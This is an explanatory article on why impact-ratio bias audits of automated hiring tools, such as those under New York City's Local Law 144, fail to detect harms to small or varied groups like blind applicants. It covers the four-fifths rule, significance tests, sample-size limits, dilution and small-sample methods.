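# Harms to small and varied groups that aggregate audit statistics cannot detect

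## How an impact-ratio audit works and whom it covers

Many employers now use software to help choose whom to hire. A program may rank résumés, score recorded interviews, or rate how applicants play a short computer game. A bias audit checks whether such a system treats some people worse than others. Auditors usually sort applicants into groups, such as men and women, and compare how often the system advances members of each group. This is called an aggregate audit because it judges the system by comparing average outcomes between groups.

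Aggregate audits work best when groups are large, when their members interact with the system in similar ways, and when someone has recorded who belongs to each group. Disabled job applicants generally don't meet these conditions. There are few of them in most applicant pools, and employers mostly do not know which applicants are disabled. A computer game used to screen applicants would also pose very different problems for a blind person than for a person with epilepsy.

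### Rates, ratios and tests

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's members whom the system advances or approves. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. An auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group that did best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Both definitions appear in this form in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, which implements the city's audit law. The department also included an invented data set to illustrate the calculation. In it, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). Men are the most selected group, so their impact ratio is 1.00 by definition, and the women's is 0.470 ÷ 0.480, or 0.979.

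The customary American standard for judging an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The women's ratio in the example, 0.979, is well above that threshold.

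An impact ratio carries no information about how many people stand behind it. Four out of ten against five out of ten gives 0.8, and so does 4,000 out of 10,000 against 5,000 out of 10,000, though the first gap could easily be luck and the second could not. A significance test deals with this by comparing the observed gap with the gaps that chance alone would tend to produce. For two selection rates the standard choice is the two-proportion z-test:

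z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The numerator is the gap between the two rates, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance gap if the tool treats the groups alike. The denominator shrinks as the groups grow. By convention, analysts call a gap significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone produces about one time in twenty.

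For the city's men and women, the gap is 0.0099 and the denominator is 0.0198, so z is 0.50. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 62% of the time, so these figures give no evidence of a difference between the sexes.

How reassuring that is depends on the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a disparity of a given size when one exists. Suppose the tool really did favor men, with true rates of 48% for men and 42% for women. The z-test would find a significant difference about 86% of the time with the city's 2,571 applicants, but only about 16% of the time with a tenth as many. A result of "no significant difference" from the smaller audit would therefore be very weak evidence that the tool doesn't favor men.

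### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to require employers to commission and publish audits like this, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law. The City Council passed the measure in November 2021, it became law without the mayor's signature, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Connecticut has since drawn on the New York law for its own, so the New York law is a good example of the type.

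The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The department's rule limits this requirement to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer who treats a score as one of several equally weighted criteria needs no audit.

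The data must normally be historical, from the tool's use on real candidates, and can come from several employers. An employer may use other companies' records if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain how it was produced. The rule does not define "statistically significant" or require a significance test. It defines a candidate as someone who has submitted the necessary information in the format the employer requires, so the audit does not count people who give up on an unusable application form.

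From these records the auditor computes selection rates and impact ratios by sex, then by race or ethnicity (seven categories in the city's example), then by combinations of the two (fourteen). A few rows from the intersectional part of the example show how quickly the groups get smaller. The last column gives each group's share of the 2,571 people in the calculation.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Share of data |
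|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 | 16.0% |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 | 8.8% |
| Pacific Islander women | 32 | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 | 1.2% |
| Native American men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 | 0.9% |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 | 0.7% |

Native American women are the only one of the fourteen groups with an impact ratio below four-fifths, but the z-test against white men gives 0.89, well short of significance. Neither measure is very reliable with only 17 people in the group. If the tool had advanced one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90.

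To address this kind of instability, New York City's codified rule lets an auditor exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data from the impact-ratio calculations. In the example, the auditor could drop the last three rows of the table, as well as Native Americans of both sexes combined. The published summary must still include the auditor's reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

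For applicants whose sex or race was not recorded, the summary is required to give only their number, so a reader cannot tell how many of them the tool advanced. The example has 250 such applicants, more than all its Native American and Pacific Islander applicants combined.

Some tools score applicants without selecting them. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An applicant who scored zero because the test did not work for them therefore counts the same as one who scored one point below the median.

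Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit under another statute.

These calculations do not include disability. The Council took its categories from the sex, race and ethnicity section of the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC each year. Fortune (2021) reported that Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the bill left out bias by disability and age, which is harder to detect. The law's notice provisions do offer disabled candidates some help. The employer must announce the tool at least ten business days ahead, name the characteristics it assesses, and include instructions for requesting an accommodation or another selection process. But the department's rule explicitly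 does not require employers to provide an alternative process.

Local Law 144 covers the categories that employers are "required" to report on the EEO-1 form. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending that report, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). If the proposal becomes final, the city will probably have to write its own list of categories.

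Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department that enforces the law accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives. The law was still in force in August 2026,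 when Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, advised employers to keep up their annual audits. They also describe the Connecticut law, which takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices to applicants but no bias audit.

### A gap between groups, or one person's lost chance

The impact ratio grew out of the legal doctrine of disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a practice can break this law without any intent to discriminate if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. The harm it addresses is a disparity between groups, so comparing their selection rates is the natural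 way to look for it.

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) also uses a different concept, screen-out, which is the loss of an opportunity because a disability lowers a person's result on a selection criterion or keeps them from meeting it. The EEOC explained how this applies to software in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software*, a technical assistance document from May 2022. One example is a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in their work history, including an applicant who had stopped working for medical treatment. Another is interview software that infers problem-solving ability from speech patterns and gives a low score to a person with a speech impediment.

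To bring a claim, an applicant must show that the criterion has this effect, or tends to have it, on a class of disabled people or on just one disabled person. The employer can defend the criterion as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but must also show that no reasonable accommodation (a change such as extra time or an alternative test) would have let the person meet it. Screen-out is unlawful when the person could do the essential parts of the job, with an accommodation if the law requires one. None of this requires a selection rate. The EEOC pointed out in a footnote that the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, do not apply to disability discrimination.

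In Question 10 of the document, the EEOC explained what vendors typically mean when they advertise a tool as "bias-free". They have run the tool on people from different demographic groups, compared the average results, and adjusted the tool until the difference shrank or disappeared. This is a reasonable way to reduce disparate impact by race or sex. But the agency wrote that doing the same for disability would not ensure that the tool never screens out a disabled person, because a person may do badly because of their own disability "regardless of how well other individuals with disabilities fare on the assessment".

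A group's average can rise even when some of its members do no better. If a vendor relaxes the time limit on a game, applicants with some conditions will do better, and the mean score for disabled applicants may match everyone else's, but an applicant who cannot see the screen will still score nothing. The agency also noted that a vendor testing its tool on employees or other subjects will generally have no way to know which of them have a disability.

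The Department of Justice, which enforces the ADA against state and local governments, took the same view in a companion document, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*. In its example, a state transportation agency that designs its hiring technology to be fair to blind applicants may still break the law if the technology discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

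The agencies' guidance establishes only that equal averages don't prove that a tool screens nobody out. Neither agency argued that group comparisons are useless for disability. A large shortfall among disabled applicants would be good evidence that something is wrong, and the statute refers to a class of individuals as well as to a single individual.

### What remains of the federal guidance

The EEOC's ADA document is no longer on the agency's website. The agency took down its material on AI and discrimination soon after Andrea Lucas became acting chair in January 2025. *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* (Cullen, 2025) reported the removals on January 27, and K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025) gives the same date for the removal of a related 2023 document on Title VII. The exact date for the ADA document is less clear, but Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated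 Litigation* (2026) lists it among the items removed, and the National Law Review found that its old address leads to an error page. The document was never binding, and the ADA provisions it explained still apply. The Justice Department's companion document was still online in mid-2026.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims. On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional, and it specifically named the Uniform Guidelines. The federal government's personnel office then removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC has also moved to rescind them and has sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact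 Guidance*.

The four-fifths rule remains legally relevant even as it loses its official status. The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as the law firm Husch Blackwell advised its clients in July 2026, and private plaintiffs and state and local agencies can still pursue claims. One private suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is already testing how far the makers of hiring software are liable. The EEOC asked the Office of Legal Counsel about Title VII, whereas the ADA's screen-out provision belongs to a separate statute.

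### Twenty blind applicants and a memory game

Question 11 of the EEOC's guidance gives the example of a business that wants people with good memories and requires a score of 90% on a "gamified" memory test, a video game that measures recall. (The vendor pymetrics built its assessments from such games.) A blind applicant who cannot see the screen cannot reach 90% and is rejected, although they may have an excellent memory and be able to do the job. Even if the test is "validated", meaning that evidence shows it measures memory accurately in most people, the employer would learn nothing from it about this applicant's memory.

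Suppose 10,000 people apply and all of them play the game. Of these, 200 have a disability, including 20 who are blind. None of the blind applicants advance. Everyone else advances at a rate of 50%, whether or not they have a disability. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

The tool screens out all 20 blind applicants, and each one who could do the job, with an accommodation if necessary, has a claim under the ADA. Even an auditor who knew which applicants were disabled would pass the tool on both tests. Of the 180 disabled applicants who can see, 90 advance, so the rate for all 200 disabled applicants is 45%. Of the 9,800 applicants without a disability, 4,900 advance, or 50%. The impact ratio is therefore 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, and the z-statistic is 1.40, below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance.

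An audit under Local Law 144 would produce a result even closer to perfect, because it compares sexes and races but does not consider disability. Suppose half the applicants are women and, in the most lopsided case, all 20 blind applicants are women. Then 2,490 of 5,000 women advance, compared with 2,500 of 5,000 men, and the published impact ratio for women is 0.996.

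## Groups too small for any disparity to be established

An auditor who knew which applicants were blind could test those 20 people separately from the other disabled applicants. This works in the invented example because none of the 20 advanced, while half of everyone else did. With too few blind applicants, or a more selective employer, the test could not rule out bad luck, even if the game still shut out every blind person. The same is true of any group that is small enough.

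### When total rejection could be luck

Suppose a tool rejects everyone else at rate r and treats the n members of a small group no differently. Each member then has a probability r of rejection. If one person's result has no bearing on another's, the chance that the tool rejects all of them is r multiplied by itself n times:

probability that luck alone rejects all n members = rⁿ

A group's results provide the strongest evidence of disadvantage when all its members are rejected. If rⁿ is above the conventional 5% threshold, no result from that group can be significant. Solving rⁿ = 0.05 for n gives log 0.05 ÷ log r, which, rounded up, is the size of the smallest group that can produce a significant result.

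| Rejection rate for everyone else | Smallest group whose total rejection is significant | Chance that luck alone rejects all of 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | about 1 in a million |
| 70% | 9 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 14 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 29 | 12% |
| 95% | 59 | 36% |
| 99% | 299 | 82% |

The required size is roughly three divided by the selection rate, so it rises quickly as employers become more selective. If an employer advances 1% of applicants, a group of 100 can expect only one success, and seeing none would be unsurprising. As the last column shows, the blind applicants' results would be clear evidence against the memory game if the employer advanced half of its applicants, but not if it advanced a tenth, even though they cannot play the game in either case.

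The resolution limit is the group size below which the data cannot establish a given disparity at the chosen significance level. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the same limit in terms of the smallest disparity an auditor can detect in a group of a given size.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how many rejections a group needs for a significant finding of disadvantage, whether some or all of its members are rejected. When a tool rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections. At 40% it needs eight, and at 50% it needs nine. At 90%, even ten rejections out of ten would not be significant, and the group would need at least 35 members, all rejected. This figure is higher than the 29 in the table mainly because they use a two-sided test, which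 also checks for favoritism toward the group and so sets the significance threshold at 2.5% in each direction.

They add that a group of ten at the 50% rate needs nine rejections "to have a legitimate discrimination complaint". That is too strong, because only a statistical finding requires nine rejections. Under the ADA, one screened-out applicant can bring a claim without any statistics.

If one data set includes all 20 blind applicants and labels them as blind, the finding is as clear as the table suggests. But if they applied to ten employers who use the same game, two to each, there is a one in four chance that both applicants at any one employer would be rejected by luck alone. None of the ten employers could establish a disparity from its own records, even though the same 20 people lost the same opportunity.

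Partial harm is also hard to establish. Suppose the vendor adds an audio mode that works on some computers, and 6 of the 20 blind applicants advance, when we would expect 10 under equal treatment. The impact ratio is 0.6, far below four-fifths. But under equal treatment, six or fewer would advance by chance with probability 0.058, which is just above the 5% cutoff even in a one-sided test, which looks only for disadvantage. If blind applicants' true advancement rate is 30%, a sample of 20 will give a significant result only about 42% of the time.

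### When one person moves the ratio across 0.8

The four-fifths rule produces a result for a group of any size, which is partly why the federal agencies chose it. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines, issued in 1979, the agencies said that a significance test is likely to miss even a large real difference when an employer selects few people. They wanted a rule that was practical and easy to administer.

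Impact ratios are unstable when groups are small. In one of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), for an impact ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for white applicants, and white applicants would have appeared to be at a disadvantage. The agencies said they would not infer adverse impact from numbers this small unless other evidence supported it, such as a lower rate that persisted over time.

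Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. They rightly call this disparity clearly more meaningful than the same rates among ten men and ten women. But its z-statistic is only 1.63, so a hundred people per group isn't enough to make a ten-point gap significant at these rates.

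If everyone else advances at a rate of 50%, the ratio for the 20 blind applicants falls below the rule's 0.8 threshold when seven or fewer of them advance, but an exact one-sided test is significant only when five or fewer do.

| Method | False alarms when the tool treats blind applicants equally | Misses when the true impact ratio is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | 13% | 23% |
| One-sided exact test at 5% | 2% | 58% |

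With 20 people, an auditor can't make both false alarms and misses rare. Using the four-fifths rule means accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979), published soon after the agencies adopted the rule, similarly concluded that it would leave many real cases of discrimination undetected and wrongly condemn fair practices a substantial fraction of the time.

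### Tests designed for small samples

Better tests can fix the technical part of the problem with small groups. The z-test relies on an approximation that works only when the counts are reasonably large. One common version, the Wald test, estimates the uncertainty in each group's acceptance rate from that rate itself. If a tool rejects all three members of a group, the estimated rate and its estimated uncertainty are both zero, so the test treats three rejections as conclusive evidence of the group's rate.

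Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It holds fixed the size of each group and the total number of people who advanced, then calculates the share of possible ways to distribute those advances that would leave the group at least this badly off. Raghavan and Kim note that courts already use it, with cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%. For the 20 blind applicants, it again gives a probability of about one in a million. The test assumes little beyond the independence of applicants' results. It makes the probability correct, but it can't make up for how little information two applicants at one employer provide.

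Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each selection rate seems before anyone looks at the data, and update it with the results. Ferrara and colleagues combine this with the Wald test in a procedure called SAFT (Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing). The auditor first counts the people advanced and the people rejected, both inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, SAFT uses the Wald test. Otherwise it draws many pairs of selection rates from the updated distribution, calculates the gap for each pair, and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps. If that interval excludes zero, the disparity is significant.

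When 6 of 20 blind applicants advance, this method gives an interval of about 15% to 52% for their true rate. That interval includes 50%, so the auditor can't rule out equal treatment. Reporting the interval is still more useful than reporting only "not significant", because most of it lies well below 50%.

SAFT's default prior is flat, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary applicants to the group, one advanced and one rejected. They hardly matter in a group of 20 real applicants, but in a group of two they count as much as the data. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that even a flat prior is a modeling choice.

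The researchers tested SAFT on models trained with two standard data sets, one on criminal defendants and one on census incomes, and compared it with a fixed rule that reports any gap above ten percentage points. They repeated the audit on 20 random splits of the data. For one small group of defendants, the fixed rule found a violation in about half the splits, depending on who ended up in the test set, while SAFT gave the same result every time. For a large group in the census data, SAFT found a significant disparity that the fixed rule missed. Consistency is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that a method can detect violations in tiny groups, because a method that never found one there would also be consistent.

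Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, tested ways of estimating disparity on artificial data, for which they knew the true value. They made one of six groups 5% of the records and set the largest ratio between two groups' selection rates at 19 to 1. A Bayesian estimate came closer to this value than the alternatives at every sample size. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, did slightly worse than the plain observed ratio in small samples, because some resamples contained hardly anyone from the small group. This is a fairly easy case, though, because a disparity of 19 to 1 is very large.

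### Planning how many people an audit needs

Auditors can also calculate in advance how many people they need. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give this formula for the total number:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [σ₁²/s + σ₂²/(1 − s)] ÷ (τ − t)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. In the same formula, s is the share of the sample from group 1, τ is the gap the auditor expects, and t is the gap the auditor will tolerate, often zero. For selection rates, each variance σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the group's rate.

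In the running example, the comparison group is so large that its term in the formula is almost zero. Detecting a disparity takes about 42 blind applicants if their true rate is 30% and everyone else's is 50%. If their true rate is 40%, which would put the impact ratio exactly at four-fifths, it takes about 190. With 20 blind people in every 10,000 applicants, an employer would need roughly 95,000 applicants to reach 190 blind applicants.

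The formula assumes random sampling from each group and requires a reasonable guess at the rates and the gap. Singh and colleagues suggest basing that guess on earlier audits or a small pilot study. The formula also assumes that more people are available. A vendor can often recruit more blind volunteers to try its game, but an employer checking last year's hiring cannot add blind applicants to it. For such an employer, the calculation is mostly useful for showing how little can be concluded from a null result.

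Other measures of fairness need larger samples. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, comparing how often the model correctly identified high earners required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing its overall rates of positive predictions. Only the high earners in each group count toward the first comparison, so the usable sample is smaller than the group.

Real datasets can have far too few patients per group for an audit to detect a disparity reliably. In simulations from *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing models that predict patients' risks, an audit with 500 patients per group detected a five-point gap in error rates 9% of the time, and one with 8,000 per group detected it 73% of the time. None of the 78 subgroups in the benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

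### Borrowing data from other groups or employers

If a group is too small to judge alone, an auditor can also use data from similar groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) recommends hierarchical logistic regression for this. Such a model predicts a group's selection rate from characteristics it shares with other groups, then moves the prediction closer to the group's own results the more data the group has. For example, it might estimate the rate for older Native American women partly from data on older people, Native Americans and women. Foulds and colleagues found that when groups were small, the fully Bayesian version gave more reliable estimates than the raw rates.

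Herlihy and Dudík (2024) take a related approach in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They report considerably more accurate estimates than those calculated separately for each group, especially for the smallest groups. They also compare how well simpler and more complex models fit the data to find out which characteristics drive the differences between groups.

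All this assumes that the groups are alike in the relevant way, and for disability that assumption can hide the harm. Suppose half of the 180 disabled applicants who can see advanced, and an auditor gives their results the weight of 20 applicants when estimating the rate for the 20 blind applicants. The estimate becomes 10 out of 40, or 25%, when the true rate is zero. For an employer with only two blind applicants, the estimate becomes 10 out of 22, or 45%, and the game looks nearly fair. Fit tests offer some protection, but they too need data from the unusual group to detect that it is unusual.

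Pooling across employers rests on a safer assumption when they use the same tool in the same way, because blind applicants then face the same obstacle at each company. Pooling would combine the ten inconclusive pairs back into a group of 20. Often only the vendor has all the records.

Adding up the counts across employers can mislead, however. Suppose one employer advances 80% of applicants and another advances 20%, both treat blind applicants the same as everyone else, and sighted applicants apply to the two in equal numbers. If 4 blind people apply to the first employer and 16 to the second, we would expect 6.4 of the 20 to advance, or 32%, against 50% of everyone else. The pooled impact ratio is 0.64, though neither employer has a disparity. The standard remedy, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, compares people within each employer and then combines the shortfalls. At the ten employers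 with two blind applicants each, equal treatment would advance one blind applicant per employer on average. The combined shortfall is ten people, with a z-statistic of about −4.5.

American practice has long allowed this kind of borrowing. The Uniform Guidelines permit an employer to consider outside data when its own numbers are too small, according to a presentation by NILG (2025), a group representing federal contractors. That provision may not last, because the EEOC projected in its regulatory agenda that it would take final action to rescind its guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

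### Counting an unproven gap as zero

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) incorporates the resolution limit into a fairness score called significant excess. The auditor uses SAFT to calculate a 95% interval for a group's disparity. The group's score is the interval's distance from zero, so it is zero if the interval contains zero. The auditor then averages the scores over all groups to get a single number for the whole model.

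Applied to three versions of the running example, the score works out approximately as follows.

| Blind applicants who advance | Observed gap | 95% interval for the gap | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | −0.50 | −0.50 to −0.34 | 0.34 |
| 6 of 20 | −0.20 | −0.35 to +0.02 | 0 |
| 0 of 2 | −0.50 | −0.5 to +0.2 | 0 |

The paper uses the same idea to train models. Its method, SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer), penalizes a model for disparities but removes almost all of the penalty when the evidence for a disparity is weak. The aim is to avoid making the model less accurate to correct gaps that are only noise.

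On a data set of 1,000 German credit applicants, where almost no disparity was statistically significant, SAFER kept the model's prediction error at about 0.53 even with a strong fairness penalty. Without the evidence threshold, the error rose to 0.69, the same as if the model had given every applicant a 50% chance of being a good credit risk.

Significance tests often miss real disparities in small groups. In one experiment, researchers created groups for which a model was 15 percentage points less likely to recognize a qualified person. The gap was statistically significant 98% of the time with about 204 qualified members per group, 45% with about 34, and 11% with about six. Groups with no gap showed a significant result 7% of the time, almost as often as the smallest groups. SAFER would mostly ignore the disparity in those smallest groups, although it was as large as in the others.

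The paper advises auditors to treat a group without a significant result as "unresolved" and to publish the raw disparities, intervals, group sizes and statistical power alongside the score. It also suggests collecting more data, pooling groups, or adopting policies that don't depend on significance, and looking at process evidence where someone suspects harm.

This is good advice, but the score works against it. A group that the tool treats fairly and a group too small to judge both contribute zero to the average. A vendor could therefore improve its score by collecting less data or dividing it into smaller groups. Reporting the number of unresolved groups beside the average would make that harder to hide.

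### How finely to divide people

In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* of 1979, the federal agencies told employers to compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but did not require them to compare combinations such as Black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any sex or race was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, though they added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

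In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) start from the view that a system can fail people at the intersection of several groups while treating each larger group well. But they show that the number of intersectional groups quickly becomes unmanageable. Three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 groups, even without age. Most of these groups will have few members in any data set, so their observed rates will be very unreliable.

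Ferrara and colleagues would use the data to decide which groups are large enough to audit, by calculating the resolution limit. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that the choice is also a moral one. They propose a requirement of "minimal justice", under which the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others. They therefore object to definitions of fairness that weight a group's disparity by its size. They also want measures that don't reward anyone for collecting less data.

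Their alternative is to test whether a system performs well enough for every group, without requiring equal performance. An auditor sets a minimum, such as 70% accuracy, and can then place the burden of proof on either side. Their "optimist" presumes that the system meets the minimum until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes that it doesn't until the data show that it does.

For a group of 20, under their formulas, the optimist finds a failure only if the system is right about 10 people or fewer, and the pessimist accepts the system only if it is right about at least 17. If it is right about 11 to 16 people, the result depends entirely on the presumption. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the optimist's rule also gives a developer a reason not to look for more data. When they trained models on growing shares of standard data sets, the optimist's score generally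 rose, which they take as a sign that the incentive may be harmless in practice. But those models were also improving as they received more training data, whereas a finished product does not improve when a vendor gathers more evidence about it.

Their formulas are unreliable for very small groups because they rely on the same approximation as the Wald test. If a system is right about both members of a group of two, the estimated uncertainty is zero and even the pessimist accepts the system. An exact test would correct this, but it would be hard for small groups to pass. A system with accuracy r has an rⁿ chance of being right about all n members of a group, so the pessimist would need at least nine members, with no errors, to show that a system is right more than 70% of the time for that group. A tool audited across 2,592 groups would almost never pass.

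Dividing people more finely can make a harm easier or harder to detect, depending on how concentrated the harm is. The memory game harms only blind applicants, so the harm is easy to detect among the 20 blind applicants but is missed when all 200 disabled applicants are compared together. If the game instead lowered every disabled applicant's chance from 50% to 40%, the result for all 200 would be significant, with a z-statistic of −2.8, while 8 or fewer successes among the 20 blind applicants would happen by luck a quarter of the time. An auditor who doesn't know in advance whether a harm is concentrated or widespread has good reason to test at both levels.

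## Different people under one label

More data can solve the problem of small samples, but averages can hide harm no matter how much data there is. If a tool affects people under the same label differently, their combined selection rate can look normal even when the tool shuts some of them out.

### How much exclusion a passing ratio can hide

Suppose a tool advances everyone outside an audited category at rate s. Within the category, it rejects a fraction x of the members outright and advances the rest at the same rate s. The category's selection rate is then (1 − x) × s, and dividing by s gives its impact ratio:

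impact ratio = 1 − x

This effect is called dilution: the members who fare normally make up most of the average, so they mask the loss of the others. The rate s drops out of the formula, so the ratio is the same whether an employer advances half of its applicants or one in a hundred. The size of the category doesn't affect the ratio either. A ratio of exactly 0.8 passes the four-fifths rule, so a tool can reject everyone in a fifth of a category and still pass if the rest advance at the normal rate. In the running example, the ratio is 0.90 because blind applicants are a tenth of the 200 disabled applicants.

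A tool may also lower a subgroup's chances without eliminating them. If the subgroup's own impact ratio is q, the ratio for the whole category is 1 − x(1 − q), and the tool passes the audit if x is no more than 0.2 ÷ (1 − q).

| Subgroup's chance of advancing, relative to everyone else's | Largest share of the category that can face it while the audit passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 27% |
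| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 80% |

Significance tests depend on the amount of data. If 100,000 people applied in the same proportions, the z-statistic for disabled applicants would rise from 1.40 to 4.4, while the impact ratio would stay at 0.90. An auditor who investigates every significant gap would then notice this one, but an auditor who also requires a ratio below 0.8 would pass the game however many people applied. Even the first auditor would see only that disabled applicants advance at 45% instead of 50%, which could result from a slight disadvantage for all 2,000 of them or the total exclusion of 200.

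An audit can find exact parity between two groups even if a test excludes an entire subgroup. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, imagines 1,000 applicants for a job, 50 of them disabled, and a shortlist of 20. Equal selection rates would require one disabled person on the shortlist. Five of the 50 use assistive technology, such as a magnifier or a screen reader, which reads text aloud. The online test is not fully accessible, so their slow response times could exclude all five. The selection rates would still be equal if one of the other 45 disabled applicants made the shortlist.

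### When one subgroup's gain offsets another's loss

A category's impact ratio is the average of its subgroups' ratios, weighted by their size. A subgroup that does better than everyone else can therefore offset one that does worse.

Suppose the vendor of the memory game gives disabled applicants extra time. The 20 blind applicants still can't play, but 100 of the other 180 now advance instead of 90. In total, 100 of 200 disabled applicants advance, the same 50% as everyone else, so the impact ratio is 1.00 and the z-statistic is zero. A large enough sample can reveal a diluted gap, but it can't reveal the blind applicants' exclusion here, because the higher pass rate of the other disabled applicants cancels it out in the total.

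The same could happen with other tools. In *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, Binns and Kirkham (2021) point out that when software analyzes a video interview, extra time may not help an applicant whose disability affects their facial expressions.

Gains and losses can also offset each other across jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) imagine software that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. The overall recommendation rates for men and women could match, even though no woman could become a doctor.

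The U.S. Supreme Court addressed a similar argument in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black state employees had worked provisionally as supervisors for almost two years when an examination barred them from permanent promotion. The examination had a disparate impact on Black candidates, but the state argued that its promotion process as a whole had produced an appropriate racial balance. The Court held that this "bottom line" was no defense, because Title VII mainly protects the individual employee and not the minority group as a whole. The employees still relied on a group comparison, but the ruling let them compare results on the examination instead of results at the end of the process.

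### Why disability is unusually varied

People who share a label such as "women" or "Asian" differ from one another. Trewin argues that disability is a harder case because it can't be reduced to a short list of values. There are many kinds of disability, people can have several at once, and each varies in severity and often changes over time. Autistic people also differ greatly from one another, even though they might seem to form a natural subgroup.

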